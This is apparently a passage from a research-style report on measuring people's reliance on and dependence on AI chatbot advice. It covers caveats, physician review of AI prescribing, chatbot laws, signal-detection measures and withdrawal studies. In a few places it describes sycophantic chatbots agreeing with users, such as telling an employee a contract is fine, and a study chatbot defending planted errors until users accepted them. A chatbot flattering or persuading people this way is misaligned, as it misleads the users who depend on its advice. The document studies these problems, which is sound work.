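- **Highlighting** marked words the model was unsure of.
- **An implicit answer** gave guidance towards the solution without stating it, so people had to work out what the AI would recommend.

The three interventions, a disclaimer, highlighting and an implicit answer, reduced overreliance, but generally by making people rely on the AI less even when it was right. The implicit answer made people better at trusting themselves when they should, on both kinds of task, but they took significantly longer. Highlighting had the least effect, and people liked the AI's help less when it was used. Only the disclaimer made people better at following the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, and only on the logic questions.

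It is surprising that the disclaimer did best, since it gave participants no reason to doubt one answer more than another. It may have helped mainly by reminding them to compare the AI's answer with the one they had already worked out. But they were paid to be right and saw the disclaimer on only four questions, and it might help much less after hundreds of questions. Because every group had to answer first, the experiment can't show what effect that step had, only that it didn't remove overreliance.

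Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence generally rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the AI than after they had chosen well. Making people decide more deliberately may therefore leave some of them more confident in a mistake.

An intervention that leads people to reject bad advice can also lead them to reject good advice, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose people disagree with a chatbot on 1,000 questions, and a new design makes them reject an extra 20% of its wrong answers but also an extra 5% of its right ones.

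| Share of the chatbot's answers that are wrong | Extra wrong answers rejected | Extra right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 25 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 48 |

The figures are invented, but experiments often make the AI wrong about half the time, as in the top row. If every mistake mattered equally, the same design would do more harm than good with an adviser that is right 95% of the time. The balance of good and harm is slightly worse than the table shows, because rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the person's own answer was better.

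Some mistakes do more damage than others. If following a wrong answer does ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the design is worthwhile even in the bottom row. So designers have a good reason to interrupt people only before decisions that could do serious damage and are hard to undo.

Another reason to interrupt rarely is that, as OpenAI warns, asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically. Someone who reads twenty answers a day reads about 600 a month, and perhaps three of them concern something like a contract. If the chatbot asks "Have you checked this?" every time, that person will click past the question hundreds of times a month when little is at stake. A chatbot can't always tell which answers are important, but a user saying "I'm about to sign" is a fairly good clue.

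### Checks that someone else makes

In a pilot scheme in Utah, physicians check an AI's prescribing whether or not patients want them to. On October 5, 2026, the state began letting an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for patients 101 to 500 afterwards, and then checks a weekly sample.

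During the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient gets it. During the second, the physician may find a mistake only after the patient has started the treatment. Once the sampling begins, most patients get no individual check, though they still benefit if the sample reveals a fault that the company then fixes.

The early stages are much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 100, there is about a 63% chance that it will make one with at least one of the first 100 patients (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 10%, rising to 39% after 500 patients. The physician also has to notice the mistake, and may not look hard at a prescription after approving ninety good ones in a row, for much the same reasons that users stop checking.

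This kind of review also limits the harm from dependence more than the dependence itself. A patient who never questions the AI is safer but just as dependent on it. For acne cream that may be enough, as it may be for the driver who can't cross town without satellite navigation. Review also helps people who have no other adviser, because the service arranges it and they don't have to find a doctor. But physicians can review these decisions only because each one is short, fairly standard and limited to a few treatments. It is hard to imagine anyone reviewing every conversation about a marriage, or many users wanting that.

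Rules about the decision itself can serve the same purpose without anyone reading the conversation. In Britain, under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an agreement to give up claims such as unfair dismissal generally binds employees only if an independent adviser has advised them on it. If her severance agreement gave up such claims, the employer would have a strong reason to make sure she saw a lawyer, the step she was most likely to skip, whatever the chatbot told her and however little attention she paid. The rule does not limit how often she asks a chatbot for advice.

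### Reminders and duties in law

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with chatbots as companions, not as advisers. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions for customer service and some other uses. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also, by default, remind the user to take a break, and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators also need a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue.

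China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed broader duties in draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, assess how dependent users were, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. They could not design services to replace users' social lives or encourage dependence.

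The employee would not have received either reminder, because she is an adult and her conversation lasted an hour. A habit of asking ten one-minute questions a day would never trigger a timer either. Reminding her that the chatbot is an AI would have added nothing, since she had already typed "I know you're not a lawyer." It also would not have changed how understood she felt, and feeling understood seemed to be what mainly attracted people to the agreeable AI in the three-week study.

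Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human may even do harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026) that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and that telling isolated people their only source of comfort isn't a person could make them feel more alone. The paper doesn't measure this effect, and a reminder might still help a child who is confused about what they are talking to. But the possible harm is a good reason to test the wording and timing of reminders before requiring every service to use them.

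The proposed Chinese duty to intervene could be stronger than a reminder because it doesn't rely on users noticing anything. But the company would have to recognise dependence, which is difficult. None of the automatic methods that Nguyen and colleagues tested could reliably identify compulsive return. To try, a company would also have to monitor private conversations closely, and it might interrupt people who simply have a lot of questions.

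The ban on designing for dependence would avoid that problem because it applies to the company's choices rather than the user's behaviour. It also deals directly with the company's interest in keeping people talking, which a reminder every few hours does little to address. However, a company could encourage dependence without making it a goal, for example by training a chatbot on ratings that favour agreeable answers.

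## How to measure reliance and dependence

To enforce a ban on designing for dependence, a regulator would need evidence that a chatbot makes its users dependent. Counting how often people follow its advice isn't enough, because people also follow good advice, and many would have done the same thing without it. Researchers can score reliance on a single answer in minutes, but they need a randomised trial to find out whether a caveat changed anything. Testing whether someone has become dependent takes weeks and requires some way of seeing how the person copes without the chatbot.

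### Scoring single decisions

Most measures of reliance compare a person's answers before and after advice. When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

Suppose the employee expects a lawyer to charge £100 for reading her contract. The chatbot suggests £160, and she budgets £145. The weight of advice is (145 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, which would give 1.33.)

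The weight is 0.75 whether the advice helped her (the lawyer charges £150) or misled her (the lawyer charges £90). It is undefined if she already agreed with the chatbot. Group averages can also mislead, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group ignored the advice and the other half adopted it completely.

Yes-or-no decisions call for different measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out four common ones:

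- **Agreement rate:** the share of all final decisions that match the AI's advice.
- **Switch fraction:** the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share that end right.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share that stay right.

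Suppose two groups each decide whether 100 contracts are safe to sign. In both groups, the person and the AI initially agree on 40 contracts and are right about 30 of them. Of the other 60, only the AI is right about 40 and only the person is right about 20. Nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 85% | 85% |
| Switch fraction | 75% | 75% |
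| Relative AI reliance | 32 of 40 (80%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 of 20 (35%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Right in the end | 69% | 85% |

The two groups agree with the AI equally often and switch equally often, but Group B makes much better decisions. Group A is only about as accurate as the AI alone, which is right 70% of the time. Agreement rates and switch fractions miss this difference because neither takes into account whether the advice was right. Even so, Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed reported agreement rates and 8 reported switch fractions.

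*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the final accuracy with the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own predictions and the AI's. This is a fairer benchmark than the 90 contracts a person would get right if they always knew whether to believe themselves or the AI, because nobody has that information.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at the start, including the 10 contracts that both got wrong. This matters a good deal for chatbots because sycophancy produces such cases. When the employee writes "this seems fair, I should just sign, right?" and the chatbot agrees, there is no disagreement to score, even if the chatbot's agreement stops her from calling a lawyer. Two of the reviewed experiments used a scheme that includes these cases. Researchers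 could also record how confident people are before and after the advice, or compare people who received advice with people who had no adviser.

These measures also require an answer given before the person sees the advice. Of the 22 experiments, 20 collected one, but the employee never recorded one. Committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice, so these experiments could underestimate reliance in everyday use. Twenty of the 22 also used lay people or online workers, often on tasks they knew little about, and seven used a simulated AI.

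### Telling wariness from judgment

People can follow less bad advice by getting better at recognising it or by rejecting more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how well observers pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it by counting each piece of right advice that a person follows as a "hit" and each piece of wrong advice as a "false alarm". The formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses to study when language models act, are:

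d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The value of d′ shows how well people tell right advice from wrong, and zero means they can't. The value of c is negative if they tend to accept advice and positive if they tend to reject it.

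When members of the invented Group A disagreed with the AI, they followed 80% of its right advice and 65% of its wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 0.46 and a c of −0.61. Berger and colleagues analysed ten real datasets in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 judgments about subjects including skin lesions, faked videos and news headlines. When these people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its right answers 34% of the time and its wrong answers 20% of the time. A rough calculation from those averages gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. The similar d′ values mean that they were about as poor as Group A at telling good advice from bad, but the positive c means that they tended to keep their own answers, whereas Group A tended to adopt the AI's.

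Whether people rely too much on an adviser depends on how accurate it is. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by accepting more of its advice. A warning that made them warier would have looked like a success to anyone who counted only the wrong advice they followed, even if it lowered their overall accuracy.

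### A trial of one caveat

To test whether people heed a caveat, researchers could ask them whether they would sign an invented contract and pay them a bonus for deciding correctly. A chatbot that has read only a short description of the contract advises them. Participants can open the full contract with one click, but they don't have to. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of four groups, so that the advice is right or wrong and comes with or without the sentence "I have not seen your contract."

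Suppose this is how often people follow the advice:

| Group | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caveat | 92% | 80% | 0.56 | −1.12 |
| Caveat | 84% | 70% | 0.47 | −0.76 |

Without the caveat, d′ is 1.405 − 0.842, or about 0.56. With it, d′ is 0.994 − 0.524, or about 0.47. The caveat made people warier, as the change in c shows, but no better at telling good advice from bad. The share of people following wrong advice fell by 10 percentage points, but people also followed less of the right advice. Someone who looked only at the wrong advice would therefore mistakenly conclude that the caveat worked.

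There is little sign on either measure that judgment improved. In simple percentages, the gap between following right and wrong advice grew only from 12 points to 14. Signal detection gives more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, so it treats the rise in rejecting right advice, from 8% to 16%, as larger than the rise in rejecting wrong advice, from 20% to 30%. This weighting assumes that the evidence people use follows bell curves of equal width, which may be wrong.

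If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, in 1,000 uses the caveat stops people from following 5 wrong answers and 76 right ones. The extra wariness is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than about 15 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of a question about a non-compete clause, but probably not of most questions people ask.

The number of participants needed depends on the difference the researchers want to detect. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the usual formula is

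n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290 people per group.

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Four groups would need about 1,160 people in total. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 people per group.

The researchers would still learn little about judgment from a trial with 290 people per group. The 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ would run from a fall of about 0.45 to a rise of about 0.26, so the caveat might have made people somewhat better or a good deal worse at recognising bad advice. The researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to detect a change of 0.2 in either direction.

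Researchers could recruit fewer people by giving each of them several contracts, but one person's answers tend to be similar, and the analysis would have to account for that. If someone follows every piece of right advice, their rate is 100%, and z of 100% is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the total. Ten out of ten then becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

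A fifth group with no chatbot would show how many people make the same mistakes alone. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the 80% is overreliance, because some people would have signed a bad contract anyway.

### Who left the caveat unheeded?

Even a large trial can't show which people would have made the same decision without the caveat. Among those who got wrong advice, the invented figures are consistent with the caveat changing the decisions of 10% of people and no one else's. They are also consistent with the caveat stopping 30% from following the advice but reassuring another 20% into following it. The caveat therefore left the decision unchanged for somewhere between 50% and 90% of them.

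The researchers should record who opens the contract, how long they spend on the relevant page, and whether they paste the clause into the chat, because a participant's decision doesn't show whether they checked. A participant who opens the contract, misreads the clause and signs has still acted on the caveat. Another who rejects the offer out of vague unease has also been affected by it, but without finding anything out. Participants' own accounts can supplement these records but shouldn't replace them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that some participants' reports of whether they had used AI disagreed with the logs.

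Researchers can ethically give people wrong advice about an invented contract, but they can't learn from it what people do about their own jobs. For that, they would need a separate study in which real users get honest advice and only the caveat varies at random. The UK trial of personal advice followed people up after two to three weeks but relied on what they said they had done. A stronger version would offer everyone a short appointment with a lawyer, bookable with a personal code, and count the bookings.

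The employee who signs at eleven at night may have ignored the caveat because of the lawyer's fee, because the advice didn't seem to need checking, or because there wasn't time. Making the appointment free for a random half of participants would help separate the first reason from the other two. If the caveat leads to many more bookings when the lawyer is free, the fee was keeping people from acting on it. If hardly anyone books even then, the reason was probably one of the other two.

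### Reliance in a longer conversation

It isn't always clear what counts as relying on a chatbot. In their paper on measuring overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts a model's argument for one option but chooses another. They suggest tracking how people adopt advice from turn to turn, and comparing people's drafts with their final text to see how much of the model's wording they keep.

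Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, measured reliance without recording students' initial answers. They studied 315 conversations in which 182 university students used ChatGPT for quiz questions in autumn 2023. For each conversation, they recorded whether the chatbot was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. A code of 1-1-1-0, for instance, means the student followed correct and relevant advice but still got the question wrong. The students relied fairly little on the chatbot, and unsuccessful patterns often persisted from one conversation to the next. This coding works well for quizzes, but it can't show whether a student who followed the chatbot to a right answer would have reached it alone. It also needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for most personal advice.

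Researchers can also watch how people behave on screen. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recruited 77 people through two universities and recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. Participants ranked items for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them. For the summary and the trip, they scored overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's work. For the ranking, they compared how well people did with and without the chatbot.

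They cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar ones. Five patterns were associated with overreliance:

| Pattern | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task (summary and trip) | Did not show this pattern | Read the task carefully at the start |
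| Going back to the answer (ranking) | Looked at the chatbot's answer again for each item | Read it, then finished the ranking alone |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Did not show this pattern |

The last pattern is the most interesting for caveats, although only nine people showed it. They seem to have suspected a mistake but raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made it. One said, "it convinced me." People like this would get the label that sounds least like reliance, "challenging", in logs of what users type after an answer.

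Building a warning system on these patterns would be premature. Liu, Zhou and colleagues say they don't have enough data for a predictive model. The study gave each person one overreliance score per task and applied it to every window from that task, so the analysis can't show that someone was scrolling carelessly at the moment they accepted an error. Some of the association is also close to automatic, because a person who pastes whole paragraphs containing planted errors will hand in more of them than a person who pastes less.

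Participants had only 15 minutes for each task, and the same behaviour would have been sensible if the chatbot had been right. So copying without editing shows that someone isn't checking, but whether they should check depends on the stakes and how reliable the adviser is. None of this would help much with the employee, who pasted nothing and whose important action was signing a document elsewhere.

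### Asking people whether they are dependent

All of these measures concern particular answers or tasks. Dependence is easiest to measure with a questionnaire, and several already exist. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026) adapts one called the LLM-D12 and lists others, including one on problematic ChatGPT use and an eight-item scale that draws on ideas about smartphone and social media addiction. The LLM-D12 usefully separates instrumental dependency, which concerns tasks and decisions, from relationship dependency, which concerns companionship. The employee could score high on the first and low on the second.

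*Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version* (2026) prints items from the English original. One item, "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions", fits the definition of dependence used here quite well. Another is about turning to the model for decisions the person could make alone with some effort. A third is about feeling more rewarded and pleased when completing tasks with the model, but a satisfied user who has no trouble deciding alone could agree with that.

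People rate each statement from 1 to 6, so the six instrumental items add up to a score between 6 and 36. Someone who strongly agrees with the two items about decisions and strongly disagrees with the other four scores 16, which is below the midpoint. Someone who "somewhat agrees" with all six scores 24. The second person therefore looks more dependent, though the first may struggle to decide. Research on advice would do better to report the decision items separately.

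*Always Want to Use it for Everything* gives another reason for caution. It surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. Yet the overall scores of those 74 people were on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey. On a four-point scale, their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2, compared with 1 for everyone else.

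The researchers conclude that existing scales don't match people's experience of dependence. That seems right for some items, such as being unable to bear losing access, which even users who called themselves dependent mostly rejected. Their own accounts focused more on handing over schoolwork, decisions and difficult messages. One participant reported needing to talk to a chatbot before making any decision, which a scale measuring attachment could easily miss.

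Still, people who called themselves dependent tended to agree more with several of the items, so the scales may rank people in roughly the right order but set the bar for "dependent" too high. Participants may also have used the word loosely, as people do when they say they are dependent on coffee. The study didn't test how participants made decisions without a chatbot, so its results can't show whether the scales or the self-descriptions were more accurate.

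The researchers found that frequency of use, but not session length, distinguished the two groups. However, they reported only fairly large differences, so dependent users may also have had slightly longer sessions.

### Reading transcripts and offering a choice

A classifier that reads transcripts doesn't rely on survey answers, and it can cover far more people. The taxonomy of companion-chatbot behaviours described earlier is one basis for such a classifier. But serious dependence seems to be rare in individual conversations, which makes false alarms a large problem. At the estimated rate of 1 severe case in 2,500 Claude conversations, a million conversations would contain 400 severe cases. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations would find 360 severe cases and raise almost 10,000 false alarms, so only about 3.5% of its flags would be correct.

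A company that interrupted everyone the classifier flagged would mostly interrupt people who aren't dependent. These false positives also make estimates of how common dependence is unreliable. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 in 2,500 ordinary conversations, the estimated rate would be 1 in 2,500 even if nobody was dependent. Researchers can correct for this by having people check a sample of the flagged conversations and a large sample of the others, but these reviewers still can't see whom the user talked to afterwards.

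Researchers could measure some of that by giving people a real decision and letting them ask an AI, ask a person, or think about it alone, then repeating the offer a month later. This would be better than asking people which adviser they would prefer, because they would have to use the one they picked.

People may choose an AI because it is quicker, cheaper or better, so the choice alone isn't evidence of dependence. Researchers would learn more by varying the conditions of the choice. Suppose two people each choose the AI for nine decisions out of ten when it and a human adviser are both free and immediately available. The researchers then tell them that the human has read the relevant contract and the AI hasn't. If one person now chooses the AI three times out of ten, their preference responds to reasons. If the other still chooses it nine times, they may have stopped considering alternatives,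 or they might simply dislike discussing their affairs with strangers. Adding a waiting time for the AI would show how much of its appeal is speed.

### Taking the adviser away

The most direct test of whether people can decide without an AI is to take it away and compare them with people who never had it. Most such tests have been about skills rather than advice.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 Americans fraction problems. About half could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, then lost access without warning for the last three. People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it.

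Much of that difference probably came from a design mistake, which the researchers point out. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions, including a few people who failed an attention check, removed about 3% of the AI group and 26% of the comparison group, which therefore lost many more of its weakest members.

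A second experiment, with 667 people, tested everyone before the AI appeared and used those results to decide whom to exclude. It also gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group solved 77%. This 6-point gap was smaller than the 17-point gap in the first experiment, but still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems (10% compared with 7%), though that difference could have been due to chance.

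The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. That fits the idea that copying answers caused the lower scores. But people chose how to use the AI. Although their scores at the start were similar, those who copied may have cared less about the task, which paid nothing extra for right answers.

It is also unclear whether anyone lost an ability. The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems, with the correct solution shown after each mistake, while many in the AI group had practised very little. Suppose two groups can both make 70% of a certain kind of decision well. After a month, the group with an AI makes 68% well without it, and the group that never had one makes 75% well. Only two points of the seven-point gap are lost ability. The other five are improvement that the AI group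 missed because it practised less. Researchers can separate lost ability from missed practice only if they test everyone at the start as well as the end, using equally hard problems both times.

The results also depend on what the final test covers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some people used AI for a task, then everyone answered follow-up questions without it. Prior AI use did no detectable harm, and people with less education did modestly better if they had used AI. But the questions were about that task, so what people had read in the AI's answers could still help them. A test on a new problem would be harder and would measure dependence better.

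Performance with the AI is a poor measure of reliance or dependence. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who had asked for help later solved fewer puzzles per minute alone than you would expect from their assisted scores, while people who had not asked did slightly better than before. Participants chose whether to ask, so the comparison doesn't show that asking caused the difference.

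A withdrawal test for advice should measure more than accuracy. Researchers could give people an unfamiliar contract to consider without a chatbot, then record whether they reach a decision, how good it is, how confident they feel, and whom else they think of asking. Some people may decide well but feel miserable, which is a different problem from being comfortable with a bad decision.

### Frequent use, preference and lost ability

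Each of these methods can mismeasure dependence. A usage log would make the accountant look dependent, whether or not she could manage without the AI. Someone who asks about one decision a month would barely show up in the log, even if they can no longer make that decision alone. Someone who always picks the AI over a human adviser may just find it more helpful.

Low confidence can lead to heavy AI use as well as result from it. Someone who has always found decisions difficult has good reason to ask a chatbot often. In a survey, they would report heavy use, a strong preference for AI and low confidence in deciding alone, and so would someone whose heavy use had destroyed their confidence. Surveying the same people again a year later helps somewhat, but their lives will have changed in other ways too. Losing a job, for example, could both increase use and lower confidence.

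A better study would randomly assign people to different levels of access to the AI and separately measure their use of it, their preference for it and the quality of their unaided decisions, before and after the access period. If people with more access used the AI more but their unaided decisions stayed as good as the other group's, they would have picked up a habit without losing ability. If they also came to prefer the AI more, the habit might still crowd out other advice later. A decline in the quality of unaided decisions from each person's own starting point would be evidence of lost ability, and a decline that remained after a few weeks without the AI would be evidence that the loss lasts.

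As more people use chatbots, it will become harder to find people who have never had an AI, and those who still don't use one may distrust them. The comparison group will mostly be people who never had the AI for the task being studied, so the study will measure the effect of additional use, which may be smaller than the effect of starting.

### Studying dependence without causing it

Researchers who gave people an agreeable adviser for a year to see whether they became dependent would be trying to cause the harm they were studying. Participants could consent, but they could hardly know in advance what it would be like to lose confidence in their own judgment, and the researchers couldn't promise to restore that confidence. Describing the risk fully might also make people guard against it, which would spoil the result.

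The fraction experiments avoid most of this problem because they last about 15 minutes and concern a skill that people can practise again. In longer studies, reducing dependence would be more acceptable than inducing it. Researchers could take people who already ask a chatbot about most decisions and randomly assign some to a version with boundaries, such as one that asks for their view first. Or they could ask a random half to stop using it for two weeks, then compare how both groups decide without the chatbot.

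A study that asks people to stop using a chatbot would tend to make stopping look easier than it is, because the most dependent users are the least likely to volunteer and the most likely to drop out. Researchers could at least make this bias visible by reporting how many people refused or dropped out, and how much those people had been using the chatbot.

Taking the chatbot away can also do harm. A tenant in the middle of an eviction shouldn't lose their only source of advice just to provide a comparison group, so researchers would have to exclude such people or offer them a human adviser during the study. If researchers exclude them, the findings won't cover the users with the fewest alternatives.
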